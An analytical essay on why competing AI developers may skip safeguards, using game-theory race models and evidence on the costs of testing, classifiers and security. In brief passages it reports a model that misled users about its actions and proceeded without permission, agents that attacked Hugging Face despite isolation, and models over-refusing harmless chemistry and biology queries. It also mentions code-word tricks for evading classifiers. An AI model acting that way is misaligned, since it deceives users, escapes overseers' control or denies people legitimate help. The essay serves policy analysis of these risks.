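# Why competing AI developers may build without safeguards: incentives, detection and secrecy

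## What it means to build AI without safeguards, and why a developer might

Developers of advanced AI can lower the risk from their systems by testing a model before release, protecting it from theft, monitoring how customers use it, or waiting. These measures take money or time. According to a familiar argument in AI governance, competition between developers therefore pushes them to skip the measures, especially where no outsider can see or punish the omission.

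Suppose a laboratory has a new model ready for release and a rival is a few weeks behind. One more safety test, such as checking whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, would take a month. No law requires the test, and no customer has asked for it. If the laboratory runs the test, the rival will probably release first. If it skips the test and the model turns out to be harmless, nobody outside will learn that the test was skipped.

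The leading US laboratories are normally a few weeks apart. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic overtook Google for first place on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability benchmarks. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts 44 models released by these three companies and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Their best model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the Chinese lag at up to nine months, compared with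 an estimate of three to six months in September. Both countries' governments support their developers. The US restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, and its AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, while China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The companies, at least, are in a *race*, meaning a contest in which a developer gains more by arriving before its rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the word more strictly. An actor races if its decisions about AI serve mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, before anyone else does. They doubted in 2025 that a race in this sense was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many frontier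 models were free to download. The laboratory with the untested model faces the same choice under either definition.

### What counts as unguarded

A *safeguard* is anything a developer does, at some disadvantage to itself, to lower the risk from its AI, such as testing, monitoring, security, limits on use or delay. *Unguarded development* means leaving out safeguards that the developer knows of and has the means to adopt. A laboratory that tests its AI for help with weapons but not for deception is partly unguarded, and most real projects probably fall between the extremes.

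*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) acknowledges that responsibility comes in degrees but uses a single threshold to keep its analysis simple. A developer has acted responsibly if most people would tolerate the level of risk and accept the evidence behind that estimate. By this standard, the laboratory that skips its test falls short even if its model is harmless, because it never gathered the evidence.

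A careless developer can look the same from outside as one that deliberately omits safeguards. Askell and her co-authors point out that a company may fail to foresee the consequences of spending little on safety, and so break with good practice unintentionally. It may also be overconfident about a system that even its builders find hard to interpret. Information helps a careless developer, but one that knowingly skips the test already has that information, and only a change in its incentives is likely to change its behavior.

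A developer may also know of a test and sincerely believe it is worthless. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that pre-release evaluations often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, so this belief can be reasonable. But a company that stands to lose its lead also has a motive to conclude that the test is uninformative, and outsiders who cannot see its reasoning have no good way to tell whether the belief is sincere.

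A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets anyone run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues treat this open release as a distinct problem for risk management because people can copy and modify the model outside any controlled environment, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. They also expect open weights to help more researchers study highly capable systems. Open release can be unguarded in the sense that the developer gives up monitoring and limits on use. But a developer may test a model thoroughly before releasing its weights, and a company may keep its weights private without testing the model at all.

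A developer can inhibit unguarded development by holding itself back or by helping to hold others back through rules and agreements, and it can do either without the other. One example, which Askell and colleagues discuss, is facial recognition. Microsoft argued that the technology could be used to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation requiring every company to invest in reducing those risks. A firm in that position may find the safeguard too expensive to adopt alone and still want a law that imposes it on everyone, itself included. In principle, a laboratory could also be strict with itself while lobbying against any rule for the industry.

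### Two developers, four outcomes

Two ideas from economics and game theory explain why a developer might want a rule but not act on its own. One is the *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on others and that whoever causes it therefore leaves out of the decision. When Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 for a possible brake fault, the fault endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Drivers can refuse to pay for a car with bad brakes, but pedestrians do not have this influence because they are not customers, so a carmaker that listened only to its customers would spend too little on brakes.

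An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, although one friend would have preferred to meet at the other. A situation can thus have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be the best outcome for any given party.

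Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep or leave out their safeguards, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them for the choice between racing and not racing, but the same ordering fits a choice about safeguards. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B goes unguarded |
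|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes unguarded** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by going unguarded. If B goes unguarded, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by going unguarded too. Going unguarded is better for A in both cases, and by symmetry for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and its only equilibrium is for both to go unguarded. With more than two levels of safety, the same incentive can lower safety gradually, as each developer cuts its safeguards a little to keep its place and the others respond by cutting theirs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this dynamic into a formal race model.

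The game changes if mutual restraint is worth 5 to each developer instead of 3, perhaps because both have come to fear an accident that would ruin the whole industry. If B uses safeguards, A now gets 5 by using them too and only 4 by going without. If B goes without, A still does better to do the same. There are now two equilibria, one in which both developers use safeguards and one in which neither does. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Neither developer gains by exploiting the other's restraint, but each may still abandon safeguards for fear that the other will.

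Askell and colleagues give the general condition: A should hold back if doing so has a higher expected payoff, averaged over what B might do, than going unguarded. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. With the changed table, the condition is 5p > 4p + 2(1 − p), which holds when p is above two thirds. In the original table, no value of p is high enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with a more hopeful table, in which they also cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, since winning may not bring lasting dominance, and the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, since its dangers are large. With those payoffs, A should hold back if p is above one third.

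Rivals can therefore reach restraint by trusting each other more, increasing what they jointly gain from safety, or reducing what a developer loses if it alone shows restraint. They can also reduce what a developer gains by exploiting a cautious rival, or come to see a mutual race as more harmful. Askell and colleagues note that any such change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, while some changes solve only the assurance game.

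Which table describes AI depends on how bad the developers believe a failure would be for themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a contest between states over superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, because war, loss of control and domestic upheaval would hurt the winner too. But in one of the paper's examples, a state that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system may still build it, because it sees a 20 percent chance that its adversary will build one if it abstains. Roussel and colleagues model this dependence for two states, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are evenly matched and think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the value of winning safely, both race. When they think the harm would be very large, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these extremes, they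 are in the assurance game. If one state is well ahead, the model also allows a result in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Because these choices depend on perceptions, two governments looking at the same technology could be playing different games.

Developers may not even face a dilemma. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each, while two safe players earn 1 each, so both prefer the unsafe outcome if the risk of disaster is left out. The dilemma appears only when the risk that builds up over the whole race is counted. By the paper's figures, two players who are always safe do better once the risk of losing everything passes about 13 percent.

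### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting developers to build AI without safeguards has to explain where the payoffs come from, not just list them in a table. It rests on five premises.

1. Safeguards cost the developer speed, money or capability.
2. Being ahead is worth enough for that cost to matter.
3. Much of the harm from missing safeguards falls on others.
4. The omission is unlikely to be detected or penalised.
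5. One developer's restraint does not stop the rest.

If all five hold, a self-interested developer does better by building without safeguards. This conclusion depends on the developer being self-interested. Askell and colleagues analyse companies as pure profit-seekers to study a worst case, but they say this picture is not plausible, since the people who run and staff these companies care what their products do. They add that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

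A rough inequality shows how the parts fit together. Let G be what the developer gains by skipping a safeguard, H the extra expected harm to everyone, s the share of that harm the developer itself bears, q the chance of a penalty and F its size. Skipping pays when

G > s × H + q × F.

In an invented set of figures for the laboratory in the example, releasing a month earlier is worth $100 million. Skipping the test adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage, so the expected harm, H, is $200 million. The laboratory would bear a tenth of that, or $20 million. It also faces a 5 percent chance of a $400 million fine, which adds another $20 million in expected cost. The total of $40 million is well below the $100 million gain, so the laboratory skips the test. A company that had to bear all the damage would run the test, because the $200 million expected harm exceeds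 the gain.

The fifth premise lowers H. If the rival is about to release a model with the same flaw, an accident may happen anyway, so the test prevents less harm than it seems to. That weakens the case for restraint even for a developer that cares about the public as much as about its profits. Askell and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a company thinks its own system is worse than no system at all but releases it because it expects the rival's to be even worse.

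These premises concern different things, so different evidence is relevant to each. The premise that safeguards take time or money is mainly about technology. An automated test that took a day instead of a month would make the example much weaker, even if the law and the market stayed the same.

People disagree about how much a lead is worth in the market. Bengio and colleagues warn that a company which delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But Askell and colleagues cite research on other industries in which late entrants often did better than the first, partly because they could build on the pioneer's research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, one participant expected firms to release models even when they internally understand that outsized harms are probable.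 Another thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the backlash it would bring.

Competition can raise spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it is not fully compensated for the value its safety work creates. This result counts against the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it is less informative about rivalry between laboratories, since Tsoy's model includes only one.

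The claim that one developer's restraint leaves the others free to continue is also largely about markets, specifically how many rivals there are and how close they are. It holds only while no common rule binds them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether profit-seeking firms could slow down together without a government, taking up the September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "pacing the frontier".

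Institutions mostly determine who pays for harm and who finds out that a safeguard was left out. Technology determines how far an accident spreads, but courts and regulators decide how much of the damage the developer must pay for. Bengio and colleagues report that legal liability for AI harms remains unclear, that developers keep much of what they know about their systems private, and that the leading companies have internal models more capable than any they offer the public. Even under a strict liability rule, a company cannot pay more than it can raise, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

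Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together made companies bear more of the cost of their own failures.

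## What safeguards cost a developer, and when they pay

The argument's first premise is that safeguards slow a developer down, cost it money or make its AI less capable. In the invented example, a single test delayed the laboratory by a month and cost it $100 million. Figures for real safeguards are patchy, and many come from the companies that run them. Those companies have reasons to tell customers that a safeguard costs little and to tell regulators that it is a sacrifice.

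Askell and colleagues expect safety to have some cost because a safer product has to satisfy more constraints and needs more research and testing. A careful project will take more time and money than a careless one if the developer could have used the same staff and machines to build a less constrained system sooner. Safety can also rule out a profitable product altogether or make a product less attractive, as when a carmaker limits the speed of a self-driving car.

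### Time before release

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Dario Amodei ordered further tests, and after almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, adds that Amodei found the delay painful. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion.

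OpenAI gave testers six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but only days for its newest models in 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which draws on the Financial Times. The shorter schedule may reflect more efficient testing, less testing, or both. OpenAI pointed to automated tools and to tests on near-final versions of its models, while one tester called the schedule reckless.

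Publishing the results takes effort too. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's risks, often run to hundreds of pages. Amodei writes, in a passage that Lockwood quotes on a personal website, that the company could have put this effort into gaining a commercial advantage instead.

Delays to training can last longer than delays to release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

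### Computing power

Among safeguards, misuse classifiers have the best-documented running cost. These programs read users' exchanges with a model and block those that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's first version, from 2025, raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Its successor adds about 1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

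The first version of Anthropic's classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise a dangerous answer by setting up code words in the request. Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads both together, which blocked more attacks but raised computing use by 50 percent. To reduce this, the company first screens every exchange with a filter that needs little extra computing, because it reads internal activations the model already produces when answering. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that this uses 40 times less computing than running the classifier on every exchange.

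In August 2026, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest work with a system that, by its own account, adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of that work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company does not plan to bill customers for this. The figure cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 1 percent, which is for a different safeguard and covers traffic to a commercial model.

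Monitoring costs money, and a developer short of chips also gives up some capability to do it, because the same chips could train the next model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training, it also moved resources towards safety.

### Lost usefulness

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

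Some customers bear a heavier burden than these averages show. The technical paper on the first system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a benchmark of much harder science questions. A student revising for an exam would hardly notice the safeguard, but a research chemist might well switch to another provider. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests that some of the errors result from the classifier's limited capability in chemistry and will become less common as classifiers improve.

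Outside researchers have found large differences even between models from one company. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Anthropic models screen biological sequences, some of which encoded toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of the toxins, a difference within the margin of error, but only 7 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences. Sonnet was therefore much more likely than Opus to obstruct legitimate users, though the two models refused toxins at similar rates.

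*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a comparable pattern with questions about culture in 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of benign ones. The gap between the two rates depended on how the developer had trained the model, not on the model's size, and within two model families it grew with each further stage of training.

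Safety training can also weaken abilities unrelated to dangerous requests, a loss researchers call a *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in performance on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and coding. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts any loss of usefulness on harmless queries. It compares the trained model with a version that never had safety training, so that weaknesses the model already had, such as limited knowledge of Swahili, are not counted as part of the loss.

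*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety scores came with larger losses of general ability. The survey defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of this kind, but other work gives reason to doubt that it is inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the loss, including using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a wider range of evidence and finds that the trade-off varies with training and evaluation methods. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

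*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to general capability. Its own technique adds synthetic text to the data a model first trains on. It needs no new algorithm and appears to have only a marginal effect on capability.

### Security and withheld models

Strengthening security can also delay development. Anthropic paused the initial training of a new model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. It disclosed the pause in the filing for its stock market listing and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) relays these details from Reuters. Companies must use such filings to alert investors to anything that might hurt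 the business, so the warning shows that Anthropic considered the risk worth disclosing, but doesn't show how large the risk was.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind several layers of network controls. It also requires stronger evidence of safe behavior before a model advances to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but does not quantify the delay.

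The revenue a developer loses by withholding a model is the hardest cost to measure, because nobody can observe what the model would have earned. Some of that revenue can go to rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to the general public, though it seemed nearly as capable of carrying out a cyberattack. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that OpenAI relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users and gave fuller access only to people it had vetted. Customers who wanted a model that strong could therefore buy one from OpenAI while Anthropic withheld Mythos.

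So the first premise holds, but the burden ranges from about 1 percent of computing power to months of delay, and it can fall quickly. A developer that rejected misuse classifiers in 2025 because they were expensive to run would have had a much weaker reason to reject them a year later.

### What markets reward

Safeguards also benefit developers. Askell and colleagues start from the economics of product safety, in which an unsafe product loses sales if the company knows how safe it is, customers know too, and they care enough about safety to choose a safer product. Customers may learn about safety before they buy or by watching what goes wrong afterwards. An unsafe product can also damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and burdensome regulation. These incentives are strongest for a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years.

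Amodei has claimed that safety helps Anthropic's sales. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for customers that want to give an AI agent access to their accounts. Investors also did not seem to mind the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, although Amodei made several other proposals in the essay announcing the delay, and a one-day price change is weak evidence of investors' reasons.

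Employees can also reward or punish a developer. Askell and colleagues note that staff at technology companies have shown how much they care about the social effects of their products. Skilled researchers are scarce, so losing them harms a developer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that senior staff left OpenAI over its focus on ChatGPT. The complaint concerned the place of exploratory research, and OpenAI's chief research officer rejected it. Still, the case suggests that a company can lose senior staff over its priorities, which could include safety.

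Askell and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Most customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the flight software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the failure is catastrophic or irreversible. The developer may not know much more than its customers, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all and even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network gives a particular output.

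AI systems also create externalities. If a court buys a biased tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the bias harms the defendants, who did not choose the tool. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, spread so widely that nobody can trace them to one company. Future generations cannot penalise a company for the harms that fall on them.

Regulation could fill the gap, but regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Rapid progress would weaken the other incentives further. If one system put its owner years ahead, the owner might profit without satisfied customers, and a lawsuit could come too late to matter. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, when few laws dealt specifically with AI, so whether their point about regulation still holds depends on what governments have done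 since.

### When competition increases spending on safety

Tsoy shows how a market can reward safety by modelling an AI supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the language model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for, and the agencies compete for customers.

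An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / N^β,

where N is the effective amount of safety data used to train its chatbot. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost that arises from imperfect training, and β describes how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The provider's data adds to N for every agency, while an agency's own data adds only to its own N.

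Each agency buys safety data until the next batch costs as much as it brings in. The data reduces accidents, which lowers the agency's costs and lets it sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those taken sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so a batch is worth more to the agency than to the industry.

In Tsoy's equations, the agency's return is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the industry's, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their services are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is also 1 and the agencies buy any safety data of their own, each chatbot ends up with about 1.5 times the amount that would maximise the industry's profit.

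The provider may invest too little in safety training because its fees recover only part of the benefit to the agencies. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately. Competition can also reduce the total amount of safety training, because it cuts the agencies' profits and leaves each with less to gain from lower costs. Adding another agency can have this effect when there are few of them.

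Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that each agency pays for the accidents its chatbot causes. The model therefore fits bad legal advice much better than help with a biological weapon, whose victims may have no connection to the agency. Agencies that spend above the level that maximises profit may also still spend too little for the public, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

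### When better performance makes safety harder

More safety training never makes the product less useful in Tsoy's model. By contrast, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who must divide their computing power between safety and performance. Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if no disaster happens, while a disaster harms everyone.

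Performance and safety depend on computing power as follows:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power the developer uses for performance and safety. B and A measure how productively the developer uses them, and β and α measure how quickly the results grow with more computing power. Safety, s, is the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

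The key parameter, θ, describes how performance affects the difficulty of safety. If θ is positive, a more capable system needs more safety work to remain equally safe, and if θ is negative, it needs less. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

If computing power becomes cheaper and a developer uses twice as much for each purpose, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, that chance rises to about 91.5 percent when θ is 0.5 and falls to about 86 percent when θ is 2. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

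A government or cloud company could try to improve safety by subsidising one developer's computing power. The best recipient again depends on θ if either of two developers could cause a disaster and one is better at turning computing power into performance. When θ is low, a moderate subsidy improves safety more if it goes to the weaker developer. Both developers are willing to spend on safety, but subsidising the stronger one would widen its lead and push the weaker one to spend less on safety. When θ is high enough, subsidising the stronger developer is better, because a longer lead lets it spend more on safety, while narrowing the gap would make both spend less.

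The answer changes if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Subsidising the stronger developer is then better whenever θ is above −1, which includes some cases where better performance makes safety cheaper. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, subsidising nobody is best at the high end of θ. A very large subsidy to either developer does improve safety, because the rival can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that a developer gains nothing from better performance beyond a higher chance of winning.

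Jensen and colleagues solved the game by computer for many combinations of parameters and kept the claims that held in every case they tested, but they did not prove them mathematically. The model also does not establish the value of θ for real AI systems, and the evidence on whether safeguards become more burdensome as AI improves is mixed. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer chemistry questions, so better AI made that safeguard less burdensome. But OpenAI concluded from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, so it took on the extra burden of monitoring them.

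### Safeguards a developer would buy anyway

A developer needs no outside pressure to adopt a safeguard that pays for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. The behavior also posed a wider risk, but customers would have had reason to complain about an assistant that lied to them.

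A misuse classifier, by contrast, doesn't improve the product for most customers, because they have no interest in making a weapon, and it may make the product worse for chemists. Nearly all the benefit goes to potential victims, who are not paying Anthropic for protection. The company may still improve its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, and those benefits are more likely to cover a running cost of 1 percent than one of 24 percent.

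A developer has good commercial reasons to stop competitors from stealing its model's weights, and it will spend up to the value of what it might lose on security. But a thief could also strip out the model's safeguards and use it to attack the public. Preventing that may justify much stronger security than the developer would buy to protect its own business.

The argument that competition leads developers to build without safeguards requires only that they skip the safeguards, or the extra amounts of them, that mainly protect outsiders. A company's total spending on safety is therefore weak evidence against the argument. A laboratory can spend heavily on making its model honest and obedient towards paying customers and still skip a month-long test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

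## How competition for the lead weakens safeguards

The laboratory with the untested model will skip the test if the benefit it gets from arriving a month earlier outweighs its own share of the extra risk. The argument's second premise concerns the value of being ahead, and the third concerns how much of the harm falls on others. Nobody has measured either for advanced AI. Researchers have instead built models of the race to work out how much safety a developer would give up under assumed values for both.

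### How a narrow lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and the others stop. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

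A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the rival. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can still win by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its own, less careful AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind when

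s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants the safest AI that will still win, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.8, which lowers the chance to 20 percent. The leader with the smaller lead would like to be more careful, but if it raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win. The follower would do so because winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win. Lower enmity also allows more safety. If enmity fell to 0.25, the leader that is 0.1 ahead could double its safety to 0.4.

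Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters more than willingness to take risks. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity and a µ of 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
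| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than the two teams in a two-team race. Information about the teams' positions is harmful because a team that learns it has a close rival has a reason to cut safety, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a level of safety that suits an average position.

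Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

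Nobody knows how to convert the few weeks between the leading US laboratories into the model's units, so the model cannot show whether that lead is narrow or wide. The model also assumes that giving up safety always brings a team closer to winning. This assumption fits a month-long test better than an inexpensive misuse classifier, because a trailing team would barely catch up by dropping the classifier.

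### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's capability is fixed from the start. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but slows the firm down.

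If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger part of them to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. In its account of the paper, the University of Chicago's policy school quotes Dziuda's explanation that the firms "try to outpace one another" (UChicago Harris, 2026). Another reason may be that a firm's safety work matters less to its own prospects when another firm will probably build AGI first.

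In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of catastrophe outweighs the prize, yet the firms still race. According to Dziuda, they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind the whole industry.

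The same critical number of firms determines whether giving every firm more computing power is dangerous. More computing power always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each has enough for both safety and speed, but above the critical number it increases the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, the effect of cheaper computing power depended on whether better performance makes safety harder. Both conditions could matter, so a policymaker would need to know a good deal about the technology and the market before deciding whether to subsidize or cap computing power.

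Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn imagines players that each develop their own version of a technology and decide how tightly to restrict it. A less restricted version is more likely to win a contest between them, but loosening the restrictions past some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the least restricted version determines whether this happens, so a player that is more careful than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players end up with the same restrictions, at a level set by whoever wants the prize most.

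In Polborn's condition for an equilibrium, the pressure to loosen restrictions is

α(N − 1)v / (N(N + v)),

where N is the number of players and v is the value of the prize compared with the loss from a catastrophe. The remaining term, α, describes how strongly a technological advantage decides the winner. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, the pressure is about a third lower with five players than with two, because one player's extra risk is less likely to change who wins. With a prize worth more than the loss, however, a third player makes the pressure worse.

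The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about whether an extra rival adds a new source of risk. In Polborn's model, all players face the same hidden danger point, so another player with the same restrictions creates no new risk. If each laboratory's AI could go wrong in its own way, every additional laboratory would be another possible source of disaster. Developers of leading models use similar methods but different data and training, so their risks are probably partly shared and partly separate.

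### What a month's delay costs one laboratory

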